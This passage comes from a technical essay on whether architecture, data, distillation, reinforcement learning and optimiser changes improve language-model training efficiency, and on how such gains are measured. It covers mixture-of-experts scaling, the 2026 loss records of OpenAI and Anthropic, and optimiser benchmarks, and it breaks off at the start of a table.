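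Whether a recurrent layer helps depends on its type. A hybrid with Mamba layers beat the transformer at most of the smaller sizes but fell behind at 1 billion parameters, with 0.698 bits per byte compared with 0.682. A developer who tested only the smaller sizes would have picked the wrong design. Merrill and colleagues attribute Gated DeltaNet's gain to the wider range of tasks the network can represent, but this does not fully explain it, because a version thought to represent fewer tasks scaled almost equally well.

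### Transformers with a steeper curve

The most direct evidence that architecture can change the rate of improvement comes from modified transformers. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) compared eight designs at compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP.

In a deep network, each layer adds its result to a running signal, which grows from layer to layer, so later layers change it proportionally less. In one modification, Chen and colleagues counter this by rescaling the signal at a few points and adding back the output of the early layers, which takes almost no extra computation. The other modification makes the network deeper during training. The network starts with fewer layers, and between halfway and four fifths of the way through, the researchers copy its middle layers and continue training. The shallower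 network therefore processes most of the text, which takes less computation.

| Design | Gain over a standard transformer at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More layers only | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Rescaled signal | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Rescaled signal and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Rescaled signal, and growth during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Simply making the network deeper gave a constant gain, but the gain from the two modifications grew with scale. Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because models trained with more compute need to be deeper, and deeper networks waste a larger share of their layers, so removing the waste helps more. When they made larger models wider but not deeper, the rescaled signal gave only a constant gain, which supports this explanation.

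Chen and colleagues searched for the best settings for each design separately. When they gave the rescaled network the standard transformer's settings instead, its loss rose by only 0.0078 at one of the smaller sizes, but the improvement in slope disappeared. Earlier studies that used one recipe for every design could therefore have missed real differences in slope. Merrill and colleagues used the same optimiser settings for all their networks, so their finding of equal exponents is weaker evidence than it seems.

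To test the extrapolation, Chen and colleagues trained a growing network with 7.4 billion parameters on 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than forecast. They estimate that its gain over a standard transformer was 1.8-fold and would reach 2.7-fold at 10^25 FLOP. But they trained no standard transformer of the test network's size, so the 1.8-fold estimate depends on extrapolating the transformer's curve. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, a loss difference of 0.03 at the test run's scale corresponds to a roughly 1.4-fold difference in compute, so a similar error in the transformer's curve could remove much of the estimated gain or greatly increase it.

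Even if the slope is steeper, the practical effect is modest. A 2.7-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP equals about seven months of growth in frontier training compute.

### Mixture-of-experts

Mixture-of-experts saves compute in a different part of the network, the feed-forward block. In a standard transformer, each token passes through this block after an attention step, and the block holds most of the parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes how a set of experts replaces the block, with a small component called a router picking which experts process each token. Adding experts increases the total parameter count but hardly changes the compute per token.

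In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models to measure how much compute a mixture-of-experts network saves compared with an ordinary, or dense, transformer. They first found good learning rates, batch sizes and ratios of model size to training text for each type of network. They then varied one feature at a time at budgets up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

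The most important feature was the share of experts active for each token. Enlarging the pool of experts while keeping the number of active experts fixed lowered this share from 100% to 0.8%. The loss kept falling as the share shrank, and the smallest share was best at every compute budget.

The size of the experts mattered too. Tian and colleagues replaced 64 experts with up to 512 smaller ones without changing the compute per token. The loss fell and then rose as the experts shrank, and was lowest when each expert's inner layer was about a sixth as wide as the model. An earlier study by Ludziejewski and colleagues found that smaller experts were always better. Tian and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the earlier study's use of the same settings for every run, and partly to their own tests of even smaller experts. When the router distributed tokens unevenly, larger experts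 did better. Including one shared expert that processes every token also helped slightly.

They summarise the results in a formula for the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model:

gain = (A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 0.117 g + 0.0167 g²)

A is the share of experts that are active, C is training compute, and g is the base-2 logarithm of twice the model's width divided by the expert's width. Suppose 3.1% of experts are active and g is log₂ 12, or 3.58. The last two terms then add up to −0.205. At 10^22 FLOP, the exponent is 1.23 − 1.674 − 0.205 = −0.649, and 0.0473 raised to that power is 7.2.

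| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain with 10% of experts active | Gain with 3.1% active | Gain with 0.8% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 10^20 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 10^22 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 11 |
| 10^24 | 5.6 | 12 | 20 |

The last two rows are extrapolations. To check the formula, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, each on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute, and the two models' final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. It also scored slightly higher on benchmarks, averaging 45.5 compared with 44.0. This is good evidence that the gain continues to grow beyond the small experiments, but the exact factor is less certain because neither model had the best proportions. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a well-proportioned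 dense model would have needed about a third less compute to reach the same loss. The mixture-of-experts model also had nearly three times as many parameters to hold in memory.

Clark and colleagues had concluded the opposite in 2022, finding that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models fades beyond a certain scale. They trained every model on the same amount of text, which probably put mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, because much of their capacity goes unused without enough text. In Tian and colleagues' fits for one design with 10^22 FLOP of training compute, the best mixture-of-experts model does about 44% less computation per token than the best dense model and trains on about 1.8 times as much text.

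Other recent scaling laws also show a benefit from more total parameters, but they differ on how many to activate. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), activating a smaller share of the parameters lowers the best achievable loss at every compute budget, and the best model has more total and fewer active parameters. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) finds that total parameters matter most, with a doubling lowering the loss by about 3.5%, and that activating more experts helps. The two results are compatible because they apply under different constraints. A developer with a fixed compute budget can lower the loss by adding experts that are mostly idle, while one with a fixed number of total parameters, as when memory is the limit, can lower it by using more of them for each token.

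Theory gives less support to the idea that the gain grows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants of a scaling law, not its exponents. Tian and colleagues also fit their loss curves without an irreducible loss term, so the evidence that the gain grows is weaker than the evidence that it is large.

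### What open models use

Developers of open models have adopted both ideas. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combines Gated DeltaNet with a form of attention that filters its own output. Merrill and colleagues also list Kimi Linear, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Qwen 3.5 among the hybrids. By April 2026, developers had trained hybrids with up to 9 billion active parameters and on up to 36 trillion tokens.

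These choices show that hybrids and mixture-of-experts work well enough for developers to spend large training budgets on them, but not that either design improves faster with added compute than a standard transformer, because developers rarely train a matching transformer at full size. Hybrids also need less memory to process long texts. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a Gated DeltaNet layer in Merrill and colleagues' model stores about 1 megabyte, compared with 128 megabytes for a common form of attention. A company that serves long conversations to many users might therefore choose a hybrid even if it gained nothing in training.

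### A test that could settle the question

The measured differences in slope are easiest to compare as the factor by which the gain changes when compute grows a hundredfold.

| Comparison | Measured range (FLOP) | Change in gain per hundredfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2017-style transformer over LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | About 10^16 to 10^17 | × 4.5 |
| Mixture-of-experts with 3.1% active over dense (Tian and colleagues) | 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 | × 1.6 |
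| Growing network over standard transformer (Chen and colleagues) | 10^18 to 10^20 | × 1.2 |
| Hybrid over transformer (Merrill and colleagues) | About 2 × 10^17 to 10^21 | No clear change |
| xLSTM over transformer (Beck and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 | × 0.8 to 0.9 |

The largest differences in slope come from studies with relatively narrow compute ranges, and the study with the widest range found no steepening. xLSTM may improve only the constant, but the same pattern would appear if small experiments tended to exaggerate differences in slope. Narrow ranges are common; *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), for example, fits its curves to budgets from 2 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP, a twentyfold range.

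A convincing test would train both designs on the same text over at least four orders of magnitude of compute, tuning each one separately. It would fit both curves with the same irreducible loss and check whether other plausible values change the result. It would also include large runs of both designs that were left out of the fit. Chen and colleagues come closest to this on tuning, and Beck and colleagues on range of compute.

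Training a standard transformer with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP would provide the comparison that Chen and colleagues' large run lacks, and would cost about $2,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. A pair of runs at 10^23 FLOP would give a clearer answer for about $320,000. At that scale, the growing network's gain should be about 2.2-fold if its curve is as steep as its small runs suggest, or about 1.6-fold, as it was at 10^20 FLOP, if the modifications only shift the curve.

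## How much is due to data and to post-training?

Most of the yearly efficiency estimates credit better methods with any drop in the compute needed to reach a given score. If a newer model matches an older one's score with a tenth of the compute, the analyst records a tenfold gain from algorithmic progress. But the newer model's developer may have used the same kind of network with cleaner text, trained it on answers from a larger model, or spent compute on reinforcement learning that the analyst did not count. The source of the gain matters to a rival because anyone can copy a published network design, but a private dataset or a strong model to learn from is harder to get.

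### Six years of recipes and datasets

Patel and Han ran experiments to separate the effect of data from that of models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and an openly published training recipe, which specifies things like the network and the optimiser. They trained combinations of the two at budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer ones, such as UltraFineWeb, start from scrapes of the whole web and select pages with a classifier, a small model trained to predict which pages will improve a language model.

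At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, or about 51% a year, while replacing the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were nearly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes got the same yearly rate from the cost of matching GPT-2, which also includes the effect of better data.

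Patel and Han could not use loss to compare these models, because loss on any fixed text favours the model whose training data most resembles it. They used OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points. Using benchmarks also makes improvements in data look somewhat larger, because some data filters are designed to find text that raises benchmark scores.

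The experiment is tiny by current standards. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 10^19 operations in about seven hours, enough under the corrected Chinchilla formula to train a model with roughly 260 million parameters on 6 billion tokens of text. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less filtered collection. This shortage affects leading developers more than the Chinchilla proportions suggest, because they train on up to 100 times as much text as those proportions recommend so that their models can be smaller and cheaper to run.

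The small scale could also understate the value of data. OpenWebText is large enough for a run with 6 billion tokens, but a well-proportioned run of 10^21 FLOP needs about 60 billion, which would take nearly seven passes over the collection. At that size, the newer datasets would help because they are larger as well as cleaner.

The 3.7-fold figure for models understates the value of changes that help with very large training runs. Many changes to networks since 2019 keep such runs stable or reduce the memory and communication they need. Patel and Han think the main value of these changes was to make more compute usable. An experiment in which even the oldest recipe trains without trouble measures almost none of that value.

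### A contest with only the data left open

An earlier project, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), tested data at a much larger scale. It gave participants a pool of 240 trillion tokens from the web and a fixed training recipe, so they could compete only by choosing better text. The most useful step in building the organisers' own dataset was scoring pages with a simple quality classifier and keeping about the top tenth.

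DataComp-LM trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens of filtered text, using about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and it scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after training on 15 trillion tokens with 6.6 times as much compute. Filtering therefore still seems to help in runs 10,000 times larger than Patel and Han's. But the two models' recipes also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The filtering classifier was trained partly on instructions and answers as examples of good text, so it may have favoured pages that resemble exam questions.

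### From the student to the teacher

Distillation can produce larger apparent gains than filtering. Ordinary text tells a model only which token came next. In the classic form of distillation, a larger teacher model supplies a probability for every possible token, and the student minimises

loss = −Σ p ln q

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the student learns at once that the second word was a reasonable choice. From ordinary text it would need many similar sentences to learn that.

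A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can train on text the teacher writes. This synthetic data can be answers, worked solutions or whole textbooks. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on filtered code and under a billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. The model solved about half of the short programming problems in the HumanEval test, roughly as many as GPT-3.5 did.

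Both methods move compute from the student to the teacher. Suppose a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, generates a trillion tokens for a student with 3 billion parameters. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on one takes six.

| Item | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Writing the text | 7.4 × 10^22 |
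| A tenth of the teacher's pretraining | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Total | 4.2 × 10^23 |

A database of training runs would normally list only the compute in the first line. Even if the teacher's compute is divided among ten students, the total is 23 times that amount. But a small company that can use someone else's teacher needs only the compute in the first line, plus any money it pays for the text.

Developers can save a lot of compute by training on the outputs of a stronger existing model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its first major reasoning model, compares two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised its score to 47% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students. Training it on examples prepared with the much larger R1 model raised its score to 72.6%, because the compute-intensive work of finding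 good solutions had already been done in training R1.

Synthetic data can also make a model better than its teacher when a computer can check the answers. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one correct solution. A developer can then train on only the correct solutions, which are better than the model's typical output but take many attempts' worth of compute to produce. The value of synthetic data is less certain in fields without checkable answers. Patel and Han did not test whether it can extend a collection of text without making models worse. They point out that progress in pretraining could stall if it can't, because the supply of internet text to filter is limited.

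### Equal loss, different capability

Kaplan's December 2026 article provides the clearest evidence that loss doesn't measure the gains from post-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site, lists the figures, which use a capability index called AECI. AECI values are close to those of Epoch AI's index, on which o3 scores 147.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
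| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as one another, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, a gain that would take more than three and a half years at the 6 points a year Epoch AI found for models without reasoning. Better pretraining gave GPT-4.5 a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and a score 10 points higher. A prediction based on loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Part of o3's gain comes from reinforcement learning, and part comes from the compute it uses to reason through each problem, which neither the loss nor the training compute includes.

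These are individual cases, chosen to make a point about loss. Ivanov's study is more systematic. It found that open models with equal loss improved about half as fast as the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75% as fast). His formula, which uses only a model's loss and release date, explained 90% of the variation in scores. This suggests that open models would have kept improving at roughly half their recent rate if pretraining had stopped improving. Part of that remaining improvement may be due to distillation from closed models, which the formula would count as progress in post-training.

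The timing of the gains also suggests that reinforcement learning played a large role. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running LessWrong comment thread that began that year, looks at each company separately. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, each company got one acceleration from reinforcement learning, and there is less reason to expect another.

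The gains vary by field. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures of capability. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the correct ones during training. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models.

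How far post-training can go without better pretraining is disputed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that post-training alone is enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. Raschka sees pretraining as the foundation that gives a model its knowledge, and post-training as what lets the model access it.

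### How returns to reinforcement learning are fitted

Developers would like a scaling law for reinforcement learning as reliable as those for pretraining. The largest public attempt is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 chip-hours and introduced a recipe called ScaleRL. It measures the share of problems a model solves from a set kept out of training. This share can't exceed 100%, so a power law is a poor fit. The study uses an S-shaped curve instead:

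R = S + (T − S)/(1 + (M/C)^k)

Here R is the share of problems solved after C units of reinforcement-learning compute. S is the share solved at the start, T is the ceiling the curve approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and k sets how sharply the curve rises.

Two hypothetical recipes show why the ceiling matters. Both start at 30% and have a k of 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from its starting point to that ceiling after 3,000 chip-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway after 10,000 chip-hours.

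| Chip-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 60% |

A developer who compared them at 10,000 chip-hours would choose the worse one for a large run.

Khatri and colleagues found that real recipes have different ceilings. Computing the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from about 52% to 61%. Many other choices, such as how to average the training signal over answers of different lengths, mostly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model needed only about a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to overtake an 8-billion-parameter model, so better pretraining can also reduce the compute needed for post-training.

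Their main test was a single run of 100,000 chip-hours, about twenty times what DeepSeek reported for all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training, though on different chips. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run and predicted the second half closely, a twofold extrapolation that is much shorter than the 300-fold one in Marin's pretraining forecast. The ceiling, like irreducible loss, is also hard to estimate before the curve starts to flatten.

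When reinforcement learning stops improving a model on one set of problems, a developer can still increase the model's capability by moving on to harder problems or starting from a better pretrained model. But gains will probably slow because the compute used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing so quickly. If it takes 1% of a company's training compute, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. After a second tenfold increase, it takes about as much compute as everything else did at the start, and from then on it can grow only about as fast as the company's supply of chips.

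### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

By late 2026, attention had shifted back to pretraining. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record, which runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. Cotra and Denain got their yearly rates of 0.022 and 0.156 by fitting two connected straight lines to this record, leaving out the internal model. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is 7.1 times as steep as the first. This ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

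Anthropic replied on 4 December with a record that goes back to Claude 1 in 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, the record ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the levels are not comparable and the slopes are a better guide. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

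### Possible explanations for the break

More compute is the simplest explanation of the faster progress, and a rough calculation supports it. Ferbach and colleagues got an exponent of 0.067 from OpenAI's scaling ladder for GPT-4 when they assumed no irreducible loss. At that exponent, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.878, about a year's progress at the old rate, takes 1.4 times as much effective compute. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.744, a year's progress at the new rate, takes 17 times as much. With an irreducible loss of 0.4 and their other exponent, 0.120, the 1.4 hardly changes and the 17 rises to 23.

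If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a factor of three, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The fast period is then close to what one would expect from normal scaling, and the slow years are the anomaly. This fits gw's hypothesis that OpenAI was catching up. gw adds that the break coincides with a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. Such a catch-up would end once OpenAI had used up its backlog. The calculation's accuracy depends on its exponent, though, which comes from models several years old.

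Better methods would also lower the loss, but so could a change in the data. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that if OpenAI added more or better code to its training text, the loss on its own code would fall quickly even if the model improved little elsewhere. Ivanov found that this concern makes little difference for open models, because models that predict code well also tend to predict web text and other material well. But he averaged over several datasets. Individual datasets agreed less closely, and OpenAI's record uses only one.

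The measurement may be misleading, for example because of the tokenizer change that Mowshowitz mentions in Don't Worry About the Vase. If the new tokenizer's tokens are 3% longer on this code, a model of unchanged quality would have a loss about 0.027 higher, which is more than a year of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's progress before 2025 would then have been faster than it looks, but this couldn't produce a sudden fall in loss in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. A change in what the model learns to predict could have a similar effect, and Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict several tokens at once. They also give an extreme example of loss failing to reflect capability, in which a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss.

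Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in trend in early 2026, which is a stronger reason for doubt. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the Epoch index rose by 10 points. At that ratio, a fall of 0.156 a year would raise the index by about 56 points a year, several times the rise it recorded. One pair of models is weak evidence for a ratio, and some of GPT-4.5's gain may have come from better post-training. But if loss were still related to capability as it was before, the indices should have shown at least some of the acceleration.

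Three METR researchers proposed an answer on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They suggest that benchmark scores depend both on how well a model predicts a single token and on how effectively it uses many tokens. According to Techkoll, they think the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. From 2024 to 2025, models may have become much better at using long chains of reasoning while their loss hardly changed. In 2026 the loss began to fall fast, and if progress in using long chains of reasoning slowed at about the same time, the indices would have kept rising steadily. This explanation is possible but convenient, because the two changes would have to offset each other quite closely.

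### Disclosures that would separate them

Raschka has asked for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be the most helpful evidence. If OpenAI's models all lie near one curve, compute explains the break. If the 2026 models lie well below the curve through the earlier ones, better methods or data must have contributed.

Separating the effects of data and training recipe would take an experiment like Patel and Han's. OpenAI could train small models with its 2024 and 2026 recipes on its 2024 and 2026 data, in all four combinations, and publish the benchmark scores. Training models of several sizes would also show whether the gains grow with compute.

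Measurement problems are easier to rule out. OpenAI could publish bits per byte instead of loss per token, and add results on text unrelated to its own code, such as recent web pages or mathematics papers. If the break disappears on the other texts, it mostly reflects more training on code. Repeating the measurement on several samples of code would show how much the small size of the original sample affects the result.

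For capability, the most useful missing number is the compute each model used in reinforcement learning. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether o3's 22 points over GPT-4o came mainly from a better method or from a second large training run that their estimates left out. Anthropic has offered to share data with OpenAI and others and, according to oaoage, wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

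## Do claimed efficiency gains hold up when tested?

Most efficiency claims come from developers who measured their own methods. The compute-equivalent gain they report depends heavily on how they make the comparison.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test meets five conditions:

- The tester tunes the settings of both methods with equal care.
- Both sides count the same operations, including any extra work the new method adds.
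- The test covers several scales, because a gain can grow or shrink with compute.
- The text used for scoring is new to both models and no closer to one model's training text than to the other's.
- The tester states which result both methods have to reach.

Poor tuning of the old method is easy to overlook because it barely shows in the loss. Suppose the old method reaches a loss of 3.06 with a learning rate copied from an earlier paper, but would reach 3.00 with the best learning rate. The new method, which its inventors tuned carefully, reaches 2.98 with the same compute. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, the compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the losses raised to the power 1/0.05, or 20:

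(3.06/2.98)^20 ≈ 1.70

(3.00/2.98)^20 ≈ 1.14

The inventors would report a 70% gain when the real one is 14%.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many papers had compared new optimisers with a poorly tuned baseline, which used the learning rate from GPT-3's published recipe. Correcting that one setting made the baseline up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters, the same speedup that several of the papers had claimed for their new optimisers.

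### How AdamW and Muon update a network

Optimisers are the best-tested kind of improvement because researchers can exchange one for another without changing the network or the data. The usual choice is AdamW. For each parameter w, training computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if w rose slightly. AdamW keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, then sets

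new w = w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step by an amount that depends on λ.

Dividing by √v evens out the steps. If one parameter's gradient is steadily 0.001 and another's is steadily 5, m/√v is about 1 for both, so both move by about η. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves.

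AdamW treats each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjusts them together. The averaged gradient is then also a matrix, which can be written as

M = UΣV^T

where U and V describe a set of independent directions and Σ contains the strength of the gradient in each. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 and moves the layer by η × UV^T. If the strengths are 10 and 0.1, an ordinary gradient step would go a hundred times further in the first direction than in the second, whereas Muon goes equally far in both. It approximates UV^T with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which adds some work to each step. Developers usually keep AdamW for the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back. SOAP and Shampoo, two other recent optimisers, also work with whole matrices.

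### Controlled benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the amount of training text that the Chinchilla law recommends. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they changed one setting at a time and kept each change that clearly lowered the loss, until no further change helped. For the largest models, they predicted the best settings from those of the smaller models.

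The researchers measured each optimiser's gain by fitting a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training text, then using it to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match that optimiser. No optimiser gained more than about 1.4-fold. The matrix-based ones did best, but their advantage shrank to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon did no better than AdamW on a set of benchmarks, averaging 67.0% compared with 67.2%. An extrapolation from 16 runs suggested that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

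The benchmark also showed that comparing optimisers partway through training is risky. Their loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls near the end, so the optimiser that leads at the halfway point may finish behind.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters and got a different ranking. Their top optimisers were AdEMAMix, a version of AdamW with a second, slower average of past gradients, and MARS, which reduces the noise in each gradient. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues' most carefully tuned runs used batches of at most about 130,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which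 favours optimisers that average the noise away. Large training runs use large batches, so Wen and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for them.

Whether Muon's gain shrinks with size is less certain. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that poor settings for large models had caused the decline. They worked out how each optimiser's learning rate should change with a network's width and depth, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers used the small model's settings at every size, the gain quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues had been more careful than that, predicting their settings for 1.2 billion parameters. But the only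 full check they describe at that size was for AdamW, so poor settings for Muon could explain part of the decline.

Apte proposed weakening the Muon optimizer's weight decay as the learning rate falls. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, compared this with constant weight decay. When both versions used the same settings, Apte's appeared to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.52, but after Xin tuned each version separately, the factor was 1.03.

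The small remaining advantage grew with size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte as the number of active parameters rose from 1.9 million to 15 million. These are tiny models, and Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes. The best weight decay also changed with size, by different amounts for the two versions. Tuning both methods once, on a small model, can therefore still make the comparison unfair on a large one.

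### Do optimisers change the scaling exponent?

A constant 1.4-fold efficiency gain equals only about two and a half months of growth in frontier training compute. An optimiser would matter more if it also made the scaling curve steeper, as some architectures may.

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found that the choice of optimizer had a large effect on the scaling exponent in a simplified model, which trains only the last layer of a network and leaves the rest random. With data roughly as uneven as natural language, the exponent for model size was 0.12 for plain gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. But every iterative method stopped after 2,000 steps, so part of the difference may come from slower methods not having finished. The paper leaves open whether the effect carries over to language models.

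Other work suggests that changing the optimiser does not change the scaling exponent. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) compared seven optimisers and found that, once each was tuned, loss fell roughly as the amount of data to the power −1/3. The optimiser affected how fast a model learned per step, but not how much it could learn from each example.

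For real language models, fitting a separate scaling law to each optimiser gives unreliable exponents. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, using more than 250 training runs. The exponent for training text was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, which would suggest that AdamW benefits more from extra text. However, AdamW's fitted irreducible loss was also higher, and the constants are hard to pin down separately, since leaving out a single run could shift several at once. When they gave every optimiser AdamW's exponents and fitted only two multipliers for each, their error in predicting the loss of larger models fell by more than half. This supports equal exponents within the tested range, though a formula with fewer constants is also less likely to overfit.

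In the same experiments, SOAP's gain over AdamW depended on whether it was measured in tokens or training time. In one family of models, AdamW needed 2.57 times as many tokens as SOAP to reach the same performance. But SOAP's steps take longer, so AdamW needed only 1.44 times as much training time. Only the time-based figure measures how much chip time a developer would save by using SOAP.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) tested larger mixture-of-experts models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters. It compared AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon that controls the size and direction of a layer's parameters separately. All three had nearly identical exponents of about 0.05, but AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and about twice as much as the modified version. The researchers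 tuned the learning rates on the smallest model and used published rules to adjust AdamW and Muon for larger ones, without checking that the rules worked in this setting. The modified version has no weight decay to tune, so it may have had an advantage.

Ferbach and colleagues report that AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to match their optimiser, ADANA. ADANA averages gradients over a longer period as training goes on, because useful information in text becomes more spread out. Its advantage over AdamW grew with model size, while Muon's shrank. The runs used batches of only about 65,000 tokens, which probably put Muon at a disadvantage.

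| Study | Optimiser | Gain over AdamW | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
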